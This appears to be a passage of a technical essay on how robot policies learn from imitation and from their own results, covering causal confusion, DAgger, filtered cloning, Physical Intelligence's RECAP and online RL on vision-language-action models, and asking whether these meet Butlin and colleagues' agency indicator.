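A cloned policy can also match the demonstrated actions by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. Its loss on the recordings is low, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians.

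Braking turns on the light, but the network has learned to brake in response to the light. The loss doesn't separate this rule from the correct one, because both fit the expert's data. The difference shows only when the clone's own actions determine whether the light comes on.

The symptom is that more information makes the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results by Wang and colleagues, who trained one network with the car's past positions and one without:

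| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in the Atari game Pong when they displayed the previous action on the screen. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem when it involves the previous action. In tasks with smooth movement, people mostly continue what they were doing, so a robot arm can score well on prediction by repeating its last movement. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses human gaze data to direct the network toward relevant parts of the image, still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

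De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset by running the network with different subsets and comparing the rewards, or by asking the expert about selected situations. Both options add feedback that the recordings lack. The copycat paper reports improvements with no access to the environment during training, so this extra feedback isn't always necessary. Torne and colleagues gave their policies a memory without any special protection against copying past actions, and they suggest this may have worked because their training data was large and varied.

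### Self-delusion

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes another error, which can arise even when a model predicts the expert perfectly. Its example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's record learns to predict, correctly, that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize.

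Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to its history. In the record, opening box 1 is proof that the prize is in box 1, so the model predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion: the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. Bayes' rule shows where it comes from. The probability that the prize is in box 1, given that the expert opened box 1, is

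(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 in each case, so they belong in the calculation only if the expert made the choice. If the model made it, the choice is an intervention, meaning that something other than the expert's knowledge determined it. The two factors then drop out of the calculation, and the answer stays at ½. The result of the action, a prize or a frog, still counts as evidence.

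A robot could face the same problem with two identical sockets, only one of them live, if the demonstrators knew which was live but the images don't show it. The delusion does not arise when the observations reveal what the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often do. A policy without memory is also less exposed, because its inputs reflect its past actions only through traces such as the position of the arm. The training remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose uses counterfactual error signals. It needs an expert who is available during training, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

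### Reacting during a task

Despite these errors, a cloned policy still reacts when the plug slips. Engineers also use the word "feedback" for this information about where the plug is, but it doesn't measure how well the policy acted.

Pala, Majumder and colleagues (2026) note in *MemBodied* that most VLA policies keep no information from earlier in the episode. If an arm running such a policy fails to seat a plug, its second try may succeed, but only because the policy sampled different actions or the plug had moved.

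### PaLM-E and its policy unit

Butlin and colleagues used a robot with a behavior-cloned policy as a case study for AE-1 and the next indicator on their list, embodiment. A person gives the robot an instruction, and PaLM-E, a language model that takes text and images and outputs text, writes a plan. A separately trained policy unit uses camera images to turn each step of the plan into movements, and PaLM-E can revise the plan as new images arrive. Lynch and colleagues trained the policy unit in earlier work to imitate people controlling a robot.

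The whole system looks like an embodied agent because it makes plans and carries them out by moving a body around a space it shares with people. Butlin and colleagues object that both halves learned by imitation. PaLM-E learned to predict the next token in text that people wrote, and the policy unit learned to reproduce human control. Arguably, then, the system only imitates planning and the use of motor control to carry out a plan. It doesn't learn to pursue goals from feedback about success or failure.

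They also support treating the policy unit as an agent by itself. Part of its input specifies a goal, such as pushing a block east. In training it can learn which sequences of images accompany progress toward that goal, and it can adjust its movements to produce such a sequence. Because its input includes some past images, it could detect that the block is moving north and correct the push.

Their objection is that the unit learns which images tend to follow one another and which movement goes with which images, but not how its movements affect the images. It therefore can't choose a push on the expectation that the push will move the block east. The correction is limited in the same way, since the unit can detect a mismatch between earlier and later images but not between what it did and what happened. Butlin and colleagues leave the question open.

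The objection combines a claim about inputs with a claim about training. The first is that the policy unit, as they describe it, receives past images but not its own past movements, so it cannot compare those movements with their results. That is a design choice, and other cloned policies do receive their past actions. The claim about training, which can be tested, is that no imitator could learn how its outputs affect its inputs, because it never acts during training.

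### Teaching a clone to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues ran such a test in a small artificial world with five variables, A to E. Some variables influenced others, and the pattern of influence changed in every episode. In each of the first five steps, the network could set one variable high or low and observe the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose what to set. Its inputs included its previous intervention and the values of all the variables before and after that intervention.

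The network learned by pure behavior cloning. The expert it copied set each variable in turn, worked out which variables influenced which, and took the best action for the goal. D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, in the training episodes, but in the test episodes it either had the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the variable that did. A network that had only memorized which variables mattered for E during training would have failed the test.

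The cloned network earned close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues found that its actions matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value or relying on correlations between variables. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered in each episode, the network learned to experiment only on the relevant five, even when no demonstration had covered that combination.

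The network did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental phase from training and testing, or only let it watch the variables vary. It also generalized less well when the demonstrations were less varied. The main experiment allowed 1,277 patterns of influence in training. With 428 patterns the network still generalized to some extent, but with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

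In a harder task, the network moved around a scene of objects shown as pixels. An object with a unique shape, color or texture brought a reward, but the feature that mattered changed between episodes. The network could alter an object, pick it up, see whether it brought a reward, and use the result in a final trial. So within an episode, a clone with fixed weights did learn from feedback about success. It learned this task more readily when it also had to predict written explanations of each result.

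These results refute the general claim about training. The recordings show an expert's interventions and what followed them, and a network can learn from them how to interpret the results of its own interventions. The finding doesn't extend to PaLM-E's policy unit, which lacked the necessary inputs. Lampinen and colleagues also used small worlds, a near-perfect expert and practically unlimited demonstrations, and they expect systems that learn actively to develop more robust strategies.

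A defender of the objection can still reasonably reply that the cloning loss would equally have trained the network to copy an expert who ran the experiments and then ignored the results, so the network uses its results because the expert did. But no demonstration contained the link from D to E, so the network can't have copied that particular choice. It copied the expert's way of finding things out, then made the choice using the result of its own experiment.

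### Robots that remember failed attempts

Robots with a memory can do something similar. After each chunk of movement, Pala and colleagues' MemBodied stores a combination of what the robot did and what the cameras then showed. The only training signal is the usual imitation loss on actions. Errors on later actions adjust how the network stores earlier events, but they measure only how well the robot matched the demonstrator, not whether it succeeded. The memory resets at the start of each episode.

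MemBodied succeeded in an average of 50% of attempts across five simulated tasks that require memory, with 50 attempts at each task. The same base model without memory averaged 6.4%. On the "battery try" task, which requires information from several past events, MemBodied succeeded in 40% of attempts and the base model in 16%. Giving the base model a series of past images raised its average to 14.8% but lowered its success rate on battery try to 4%. This drop resembles causal confusion, although with so few attempts it could have other causes.

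Higher success with memory doesn't prove that a robot uses its failures, because the robot might only remember where things are or get more chances. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes a cleaner test. After a robot makes several attempts, researchers compare its success on the next one with its memory kept and with its memory cleared, holding everything else equal. The difference, S(keep) − S(reset), is the benefit of the remembered attempts. Pala and colleagues compare separately trained policies, so their results don't isolate this benefit.

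Torne and colleagues come closer to this behavior with robots that change their grasp after failing to pick up an object. *[Paper Notes] MEM* (2026), a set of reading notes on the paper, reports gains from memory of about 11% for picking up a chopstick at an unfamiliar table height and 62% for opening a refrigerator when it isn't obvious which way the door swings. In the refrigerator task, the robot can pull one side of the door and try the other if it doesn't move, which is a small experiment of the kind Lampinen and colleagues studied. But the policy is not a pure clone of human demonstrations. Its training data included its own rollouts and human corrections, and the program that prepared its written memories received a label for whether each subtask had succeeded.

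*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in robot logs. After a failed grasp, a model that keeps written notes can record that it did not secure the object, reopen the gripper and try again, all without a separately programmed recovery routine. The version without notes can stay stuck until time runs out. The paper adds that reliable recovery will require demonstrations of many different failures and recoveries. A clone can learn to use its failures if it has enough examples of someone else doing so, which fits the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw when they reduced the variety of the training data.

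### The checklist applied to cloning

Memory changes only some of the answers to the checklist. The right-hand column describes a policy trained only by cloning that also receives its own earlier actions and their results.

| Question | Clone without memory | Clone with memory of its attempts |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the feedback? | The demonstrator's action | The same in training; in use, also the results of its attempts |
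| Do its outputs change what it senses next during training? | No | No |
| Does training measure success over an episode? | No, only the match with recorded actions | No |
| How does a later result change an earlier output? | It doesn't | It doesn't in training; in use, a failed attempt can change the next one |
| Did it learn the connection between output and result? | Only as far as the demonstrator's choices reflect it | It can discover new connections during an episode |
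| Whose attempts produced the feedback? | The demonstrator's | The demonstrator's in training, its own in use |
| Can its goals conflict? | It can reproduce compromises that demonstrators made | The same |

On Butlin's instrumental view, the cloned policy without memory is not an agent. It also fails the first part of AE-1, unless being told the right answer counts as feedback for pursuing a goal. If it does, the supervised learning used to train AlexNet would count too.

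It is harder to say whether a clone with memory meets AE-1. Butlin and colleagues say that AdA, a DeepMind system that acts in a virtual world, can learn new tasks from its recent observations without changing its weights, so they seem to accept that learning can happen within an episode. But AdA acquired this ability through RL, whereas a clone would have acquired it by matching an expert's actions, and the wording of AE-1 does not settle whether that difference matters.

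## Corrections, filtered experience and advantage conditioning

The cloning loss compares a policy's movement with a recorded one, whoever made the recording. Developers can therefore add the robot's own attempts to the training data without changing the loss. Copying those attempts unchanged would not help, because the policy would only learn to keep making the same mistakes, as Physical Intelligence points out. To make the attempts useful, a person can show a better movement, a filter can drop the attempts that failed, or a program can estimate which movements helped and which did harm.

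### Corrections

In DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the policy controls the robot while an expert gives the right movement for each situation the policy reaches. The training program adds these answers to the demonstrations and retrains the policy on all the data before the policy tries again. Suppose a cloned arm often grips the plug at a slant. The demonstrators almost never did, so the clone has few examples of how to move with a slanted plug. After a round of DAgger, the data contain many slanted plugs, each paired with the expert's movement. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that this can stop errors from compounding. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss in performance, the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the episode rather than its square.

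People find it hard to specify the right movement 50 times a second without holding the controls. In human-gated DAgger, a person instead watches the rollout and takes over when it goes wrong, and the policy later learns to copy these corrections. Physical Intelligence used a form of this method, along with other kinds of data, to train π\*0.6.

Corrections work best for large mistakes. A person has to notice the right moment to step in, and taking control halfway through a movement disrupts it. Physical Intelligence adds that even experts can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed through corrections. The company's T-shirt policy became hard to correct once it folded almost as fast as the people who collected its data.

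An arm trained with corrections learns from situations that its own movements produced, which a pure clone never does. But the training program still compares the arm's movement with a person's and doesn't use what happened next. If the person takes over only when the slanted plug reaches the socket, the correction teaches the arm to put a slanted plug down but not to grip the plug straight, because the loss doesn't connect the problem at the socket to the earlier grip. The person may well choose a correction for its later benefits, but then the person, not the training program, has worked out which movements lead to those benefits.

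People take over when they expect the robot to fail, so the timing of a takeover gives some information about results. A training program could treat the seconds before a takeover as a sign of trouble, but plain human-gated DAgger uses only the person's movements afterward.

### Copying only the successes

Filtered cloning does not require a person to operate the robot. The arm attempts the task many times, a person or a sensor marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the program clones only the successes. Like ordinary cloning, it treats every movement in the attempts it keeps as correct.

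Filtering for successful attempts can change an early movement because of a later result, even though no one works out which movement mattered. Suppose the arm is holding a slanted plug in 100 attempts. It carries on to the socket in 60 of them and succeeds in 12 (20%). It regrasps in the other 40 and succeeds in 36 (90%). The filter keeps the 48 successful attempts, 75% of which contain a regrasp. A policy that copies them well will regrasp 75% of the time, up from 40%. If it makes another 100 attempts from the same situation, about 93% of the successes will contain a regrasp.

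Like Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts as enough for minimal agency, filtered cloning makes movements more common when success tends to follow them. With fresh rollouts and a single small update, it is mathematically the same as the simplest policy-gradient method with a reward of one for success and zero for failure. Filtered cloning is therefore more than imitation, even though it uses the cloning loss.

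Filtering is a crude way to learn, though. If the arm pauses for three seconds and then succeeds, the program copies the pause too. If the arm grips and carries the plug perfectly but fumbles the last push, the program discards the good movements with the bad. The filter also removes fewer attempts as the policy improves. At a success rate of 95% it removes one in 20, and the remaining data look much like the policy's existing behavior. Developers can filter for speed as well, but the filter still keeps or discards each attempt as a whole.

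### Reward and value in RECAP

RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), the method behind π\*0.6, keeps failed attempts and scores short stretches of movement within each one. Physical Intelligence released a preprint in November 2025, and a revised version appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the default way to adapt a VLA to a robot. It uses RECAP as its example of RL from deployment, which it says has recently become practical at scale.

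After each attempt, people judge whether it succeeded. The training program then assigns a reward to every step:

- 0 at the last step, if the attempt succeeded;
- −C at the last step, if it failed, where C is a large constant;
- −1 at every other step.

The return at a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps remaining. For example, the return at an image is −60 if the attempt succeeds 60 steps later, and −360 if it fails 60 steps later and C is 300.

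A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the return from the robot's observations and the instruction. It has the same design as the policy but uses a smaller vision-language model, with 670 million parameters. The network spreads its prediction over 201 possible ranges of return, and the average of this distribution is the value, V. Training uses cross-entropy loss, with the return that actually followed as the correct answer. (The program also scales the values for each task to lie between −1 and 0, but whole steps are easier to follow.)

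Many attempts may pass through similar situations and end differently, so the value of a situation is close to their average return. Suppose one in five attempts with a slanted plug succeeds after 60 steps, for a return of −60, and the other four fail after 60 steps, for a return of −360. The value of holding a slanted plug is then about 0.2 × (−60) + 0.8 × (−360) = −300.

This is also a Monte Carlo method. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that a Q-function trained on temporal-difference errors might do better, but found its own value function simple and very reliable.

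### The advantage of a movement

The advantage measures how much better a stretch of movement turned out than the value function predicted. For N steps starting at step t, the formula is:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

The bracket contains the rewards along the way, and the two V terms are the values of the observations at the end and the start.

Suppose the value is −60, so the arm should need about 60 more steps. Ten steps later the value is −45, so the arm has made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten. The reward over those ten steps is −10, which makes the advantage −10 − 45 + 60 = +5. If the value had instead gone to −62, the advantage would be −10 − 62 + 60 = −12, because the arm took ten steps and ended up slightly further from success. A value of −50 would give an advantage of zero.

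The program can also use the formula to detect a bad grip long before it causes a failure, because earlier failures have already lowered the value of holding a slanted plug. Suppose holding a slanted plug has a value of −300, as above, and holding a straight one has a value of −60. If one grip in six leaves the plug slanted and gripping takes ten steps, the value just before the grip is −10 − (5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 300) = −110. A slanted grip then has an advantage of −10 − 300 + 110 = −200, and a straight grip −10 − 60 + 110 = +40.

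Physical Intelligence shows the same thing in real episodes. In one, the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, and the estimated value falls, then recovers as the robot refolds it. In another, the robot opens a refrigerator and then tips over the water filter it was supposed to take out.

The number of steps, N, used to estimate the advantage depends on the training stage. According to the Physical Intelligence preprint, N is 50, or one second of movement, when the company trains on a particular task. During pre-training, N runs to the end of the episode, so the advantage is the actual return minus the predicted return. This estimate is noisier, but it requires running the value function only once per example.

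### From advantage to label

RECAP then labels each advantage positive or negative, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for the task. Engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new rollouts was positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they used a stricter threshold that made about 10% positive. In pre-training, about 30% of the demonstration data was positive. These figures come from the preprint's appendix. In the main text of both versions, the pre-training threshold is instead the 30th percentile of the predicted values, which seems to be a different rule.

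Whether a movement gets a positive label therefore depends on how its advantage ranks within the task. If the top 40% of advantages in a task start at +7, the movement that scored +5 gets a negative label, even though it went better than expected. The label also discards the size of the advantage, so movements at −12 and −200 get the same label.

The policy receives the label as a few words of text next to its instruction: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". With I standing for the label, the loss is:

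L = −log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

Both terms are the standard behavior-cloning log loss, one with the label as an extra input and one without it, and α sets their relative weight. In practice, the implementation uses a single term and randomly omits the label 30% of the time. The full model combines the token loss with a flow-matching loss, as π0.6 does.

The policy learns to reproduce every recorded movement, whatever its advantage. If a movement has an advantage of −12, the policy learns to produce it when the input contains the negative label, rather than to avoid it. During deployment, engineers always set the label to positive, and the policy produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

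Bayes' rule shows how this changes behavior. Suppose that in past attempts with a slanted plug, the arm carried on 60% of the time, put the plug down 30% and held still 10%, and that the program labels 10% of the carrying on, 80% of the putting down and none of the holding still as positive.

| Movement | Share of past attempts | Share labelled positive | Product | Share when the label is positive |
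|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 20% |
| Put the plug down | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 80% |
| Hold still | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A policy that has learned these proportions will put the plug down 80% of the time when the label is positive, compared with 30% when there is no label. Engineers can sharpen the effect by combining the labelled and unlabelled predictions, which in this example could raise the 80% to 97%. The company found that strong sharpening can make movements too aggressive, so it relies mainly on the threshold.

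RECAP is based on a proof that an advantage-conditioned policy does at least as well, on average, as the policy that produced the data. The proof assumes correct advantages and a network that fits the labelled data perfectly, so it can't guarantee that a real robot will improve.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses the same advantages to weight each movement's cloning loss, and gives the policy no label. The weight grows exponentially with the advantage. With a common form of the weight, e^(A/5), a movement with an advantage of +5 gets a weight of 2.7 and one at −12 gets 0.09, 30 times less. Physical Intelligence calls this in effect a kind of filtered imitation, since the policy learns almost nothing from a large part of the data. RECAP keeps all of the data and uses the label to distinguish bad movements from good ones.

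### Corrections and repeated rounds

Physical Intelligence first trains the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, it fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations with every label set to positive, which amounts to ordinary cloning. The resulting policy then attempts the task on the robot, and a person may step in during some of the attempts. The company retrains the value function on all the data for the task, computes new labels and retrains the policy. It starts each round from the pre-trained networks, because continuing from the previous round's networks risked gradual drift. A round takes about 200 hours on one H100, a data-center chip, with a range of 20 to 520 hours.

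RECAP marks every human correction as positive instead of computing a label for it, so for this part of the data it is just human-gated DAgger. If a person takes over and drops the plug on the floor, the policy still learns that movement as a good one. The preprint justifies this rule by assuming that experts always give good corrections. The 2026 version acknowledges, more cautiously, that they can't guarantee the best behavior overall. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies the recipe to a humanoid robot in shops, keeps the same rule.

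Once the robot is in use, it runs the policy without the value function, with a positive label in the policy's input. The policy takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to compute a prediction on an H100. Its weights stay frozen until engineers collect the new data and retrain it.

### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on a fixed pair of arms with three cameras. The main measure is throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which increases with both speed and reliability. Except in the row on collars, the results below compare the final policy with one that had the same pre-training but was then fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The time limits, and the episode counts for espresso and varied laundry, come from the preprint.

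| Task | Time limit | Data from the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% after the first round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
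| Box assembly | 600 seconds | 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second |
| T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 600 attempts in each of two rounds | 97% success from a start where the earlier policy often failed |

The final policy succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every main task except varied laundry. Most box assembly failures were timeouts. Physical Intelligence also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours and used the box policy in a factory. In its announcement, the company makes the stronger claim that the espresso success rate also more than doubled. Doubling to a final rate above 90% would usually mean that failures fell by much more than half, so the two descriptions may use different baselines.

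The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method, are more useful for determining what the robot learned from its own results. On T-shirts and shorts, Physical Intelligence trained policies on the same robot data with AWR and with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Both struggled to improve on the policy fine-tuned with demonstrations. The AWR policy reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower. PPO needed tight limits on each update to stay stable, and still did not perform well. The comparison slightly favored AWR and PPO, because some of the data had been gathered using RECAP.

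The 2026 version adds a test of a policy trained without any autonomous attempts. This policy did worse on T-shirts and shorts than the full method, which suggests that the full method learned something from practice that human examples had not supplied. It is less clear what the result shows about corrections, because the two versions disagree about whether any were used. The 2026 paper describes the weaker policy as using demonstrations and corrections, but the preprint states that the company used no corrections for this task. If the preprint is right, the weaker policy learned from demonstrations alone.

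The collar test, which should be the clearest case of learning from results, has a similar problem. Both versions report that the policy improved without corrections, but the preprint's appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for this experiment. The laundry test with T-shirts and shorts is safer evidence, since the main text and the appendix both report that the robot improved over two rounds from its own attempts.

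The comparisons also leave out a policy that clones all the same rollouts without labels, so they can't fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of having more data from the robot. The poor results of AWR and PPO make it unlikely that extra data explains the whole difference.

### Tests outside the company

Other groups have rebuilt RECAP, mostly on smaller problems. The open-source project RLinf tested its *RECAP* implementation on one simulated task from LIBERO, a set of robot benchmarks. It deliberately started with a weak policy, π0.5 trained on a few demonstrations, to leave room for improvement. After RLinf collected 4,096 attempts and trained the policy once on the labelled data, success rose from 48.8% to 66.5%. Unlike the original, RLinf's version by default never shows the policy a negative label, so the policy learns bad movements only as part of its unlabelled behavior.

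*SimPT* (2026) tested a real robot on a task similar to the plug example, inserting an Ethernet cable. The 25 arrangements varied in cable length, starting position and computer placement. Standard RECAP succeeded in 18. With improved labels it succeeded in 24, including all of the original 18. The test compares two ways of labelling, so it doesn't measure how much RECAP adds to cloning.

*SimPT* attributes the weakness of the standard labels to overfitting. RECAP trains the value function on a set of attempts, then computes the labels from its predictions on those same attempts. Suppose the network has memorized a failed attempt and can recognize it from the first image. It then predicts the true return throughout, say −400 at the start and −390 ten steps later. The advantage over those steps is −10 − 390 + 400 = 0, and it is also zero for every other stretch, including the one in which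 the gripper closed at a slant. The labels can identify the bad grip only if the value function's predictions reflect many similar attempts rather than the memorized outcome of this one. The improved labels reduce this problem and smooth out brief jumps in the estimated value.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its method with RECAP using RLinf's version, adapted to another robot, because Physical Intelligence's own code and trained models were unavailable when the paper was submitted. The comparison covered only learning from stored data and left out the repeated rounds of practice. The paper concludes that the results don't show either method to be better overall. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) also rebuilt RECAP, as a baseline for a study of 96 robots, but gave each task its own value function.

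These tests suggest that labels computed from results can improve a policy outside Physical Intelligence. But they use other robots and tasks, so the figures for laundry, coffee and boxes are still supported only by the company's own measurements.

### Two differences that come apart

Supervised learning and RL normally differ both in whether the feedback gives the correct output and in whether an output affects the next training input. The methods in this section, together with bandit systems, show that a training method can be like supervised learning in one of these respects and like RL in the other.

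| Feedback during training | Outputs don't affect later inputs | Outputs affect later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Names the correct output | Behavior cloning | DAgger and human-gated corrections |
| Depends on how things turned out | Bandit systems | Filtered cloning, RECAP on the robot's own attempts |

DAgger and bandit systems each have one of the features that Butlin uses to separate the bird from AlexNet, but neither feature is enough alone. A robot arm trained on DAgger's corrections affects which situations it encounters next, but its training never favors a movement because of that effect.

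The full checklist brings out further differences. The last column covers all of RECAP, including its use of human data.

| Question | DAgger and corrections | Filtered cloning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the feedback? | The expert's movement | The policy's own movement, if the attempt succeeded | A recorded movement and a label, usually computed from results |
| Do the policy's outputs change what it senses next during training? | Yes | Yes | Yes in its own attempts, no in pre-training |
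| Does training measure success over an episode? | No | Yes, as success or failure | Yes, as success and time taken |
| How does a later result change an earlier output? | Only through the expert's judgment | Movements that lead to success become a larger share of the data | The value function passes credit and blame back to earlier movements |
| Did the system learn the connection between output and result? | No, the expert supplied it | Yes, from many attempts | Yes, mainly through the value function |
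| Whose attempts produced the feedback? | The policy's, with a person's answers | The policy's | The policy's, earlier policies' and people's |
| Can its goals conflict? | It can copy an expert's compromises | Not with a single success label | Speed can conflict with success, but the trade-off is fixed |

### Whether RECAP is reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree on whether to call advantage conditioning reinforcement learning or supervised learning. *WCM* (2026) uses RECAP on a real arm and calls it an off-policy RL algorithm, meaning one that can learn from data that other policies collected. *ALIGN* (2026) has "Advantage-Conditioned Behavior Cloning" in its title. *ExToken* (2026) describes RECAP as offline RL that obtains its policy through supervised learning. Physical Intelligence wrote in the preprint that the policy learns from all the data "with supervised learning", but dropped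 those words from the same sentence in the 2026 version.

Whether the results of a movement can change what the policy learns matters more than the method's name. In behavior cloning, they can't. In RECAP, if the plug slips out of the gripper after the movement, the value falls and the label may turn negative. If it does, the policy will produce that movement less often when given a positive label. This is sensitivity to instrumental value in Butlin's sense, and the advantage formula includes the situation the movement led to.

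RECAP's policy differs from a network trained by supervised learning to mimic an RL system, which Butlin does not count as an agent. Both have a supervised loss, but the results of the RECAP policy's own attempts determine the labels for its next round of training, whereas the mimic's results don't affect its training. The value function that evaluates RECAP's attempts is a separate network, and engineers switch it off after training. But Q-learning also stops computing errors once training ends, and Butlin still counts a frozen system as an agent.

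The same weights can produce both good and bad movements, depending on the label. With a negative label, the policy would tend to repeat what had gone badly. The label only switches between these two ways of moving, and the policy learned the difference between them mainly from how earlier attempts turned out. This is a reason to think the goal lies at least partly in the policy.

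## Online reinforcement learning on pretrained robot policies

RECAP uses the results of practice to label stored movements, and the policy learns from these with a cloning loss. Online RL is more direct, because the training program keeps updating the system during practice to increase reward. But a modern robot often runs several networks at once, and reward may change only one of them. To judge such a robot against AE-1, an assessor has to know which part learned.

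### Policy gradients on the VLA

A policy gradient makes the actions in attempts that went well more likely and the actions in attempts that went badly less likely. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, set out the two common versions, PPO and GRPO. Both start from a ratio:

ρ = π_new(a | o, ℓ) / π_old(a | o, ℓ)

Here π_old is the policy that made the attempt and π_new is the policy in training, so ρ shows how much more likely the action has become. The program then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all recorded steps, of

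min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

A is the advantage, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the probability of an action with a positive advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.36, the ratio reaches 1.2, and raising the probability further does not increase the total. This limit stops a few lucky attempts from changing the policy too much at once.

PPO estimates the advantage with a value function. It computes a temporal-difference error for each step, then adds the errors from later steps with decreasing weight. GRPO needs no value function. It makes a group of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

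A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the arm tries to insert the plug eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of one for success and zero for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Every movement in an attempt gets the same advantage, including a useless pause in a successful one. In this respect GRPO is as crude as filtered cloning, but it also makes the movements in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

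Computing the ratio requires the probability of each action. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that outputs movements as tokens, provides this directly. A flow-matching policy doesn't, because it starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement over several steps. Diffusion models have the same difficulty, and Ma and colleagues describe treating each of their steps as an action with its own probability. SimpleVLA-RL and π_RL, which applies online RL to flow-based VLAs, both gather their experience in simulators, as Wang, Yu and colleagues note in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026). Simulators suit PPO and GRPO because both need fresh attempts from a policy close to the current one.

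Policy-gradient training doesn't always change the whole model. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA by adjusting small matrices added alongside its original weights. In π0.5, they trained only the action expert, the part that produces movements, and froze the vision-language model, so reward could change how π0.5 moved but not how it processed images and text.

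### Critics and edits

A real arm can't make millions of attempts, so methods for real robots usually store every attempt and learn from it many times. They rely on a critic, a network that estimates Q, the total reward expected after an action. HIL-SERL, an earlier system of this kind, trains a small policy from scratch while a person steps in to correct it. Its original tests included assembling motherboards and furniture. ConRFT applies RL from stored experience to VLAs. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) group ConRFT with methods that train a lightweight policy to assist the VLA.

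EXPO-FT itself combines a VLA, π0.5, with a critic and a small edit network. They produce each movement in three steps:

1. The VLA proposes eight short chunks of movement.
2. The edit network adds a small change to each, within a fixed limit.
3. The critic scores all sixteen chunks, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

The critic learns from the temporal-difference error, as in Q-learning, but it scores chunks of actions instead of single actions. The edit network learns to make changes that raise the critic's score. The VLA keeps its ordinary supervised loss, so reward affects it only through the movements that enter its training data. The reward is one when a simple detector registers success and zero otherwise. In one task, the robot plugs in a string of lights, and the attempt counts as a success when the lights come on.

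Other systems leave the VLA unchanged during reinforcement learning. DSRL trains a small network to choose the normally random numbers that a frozen flow-matching policy turns into movements. This steers the policy toward its better movements but can't add movements it couldn't already produce. PLD, which Shi and colleagues also describe, adds a correcting network to a frozen VLA and later trains the VLA to copy the combined system's attempts.

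| Method | What learns from reward | What happens to the VLA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO on a VLA | All or part of the VLA, plus a value function in PPO | Reward changes it directly |
| HIL-SERL | A small policy and a critic | There is no VLA |
| DSRL | A network that chooses random numbers, and a critic | It stays frozen |
| EXPO-FT | The edit network and the critic | It continues to learn by imitation |
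| PLD | A network that corrects the VLA's movements | It stays frozen during RL, then copies the results |

### Twenty minutes of practice

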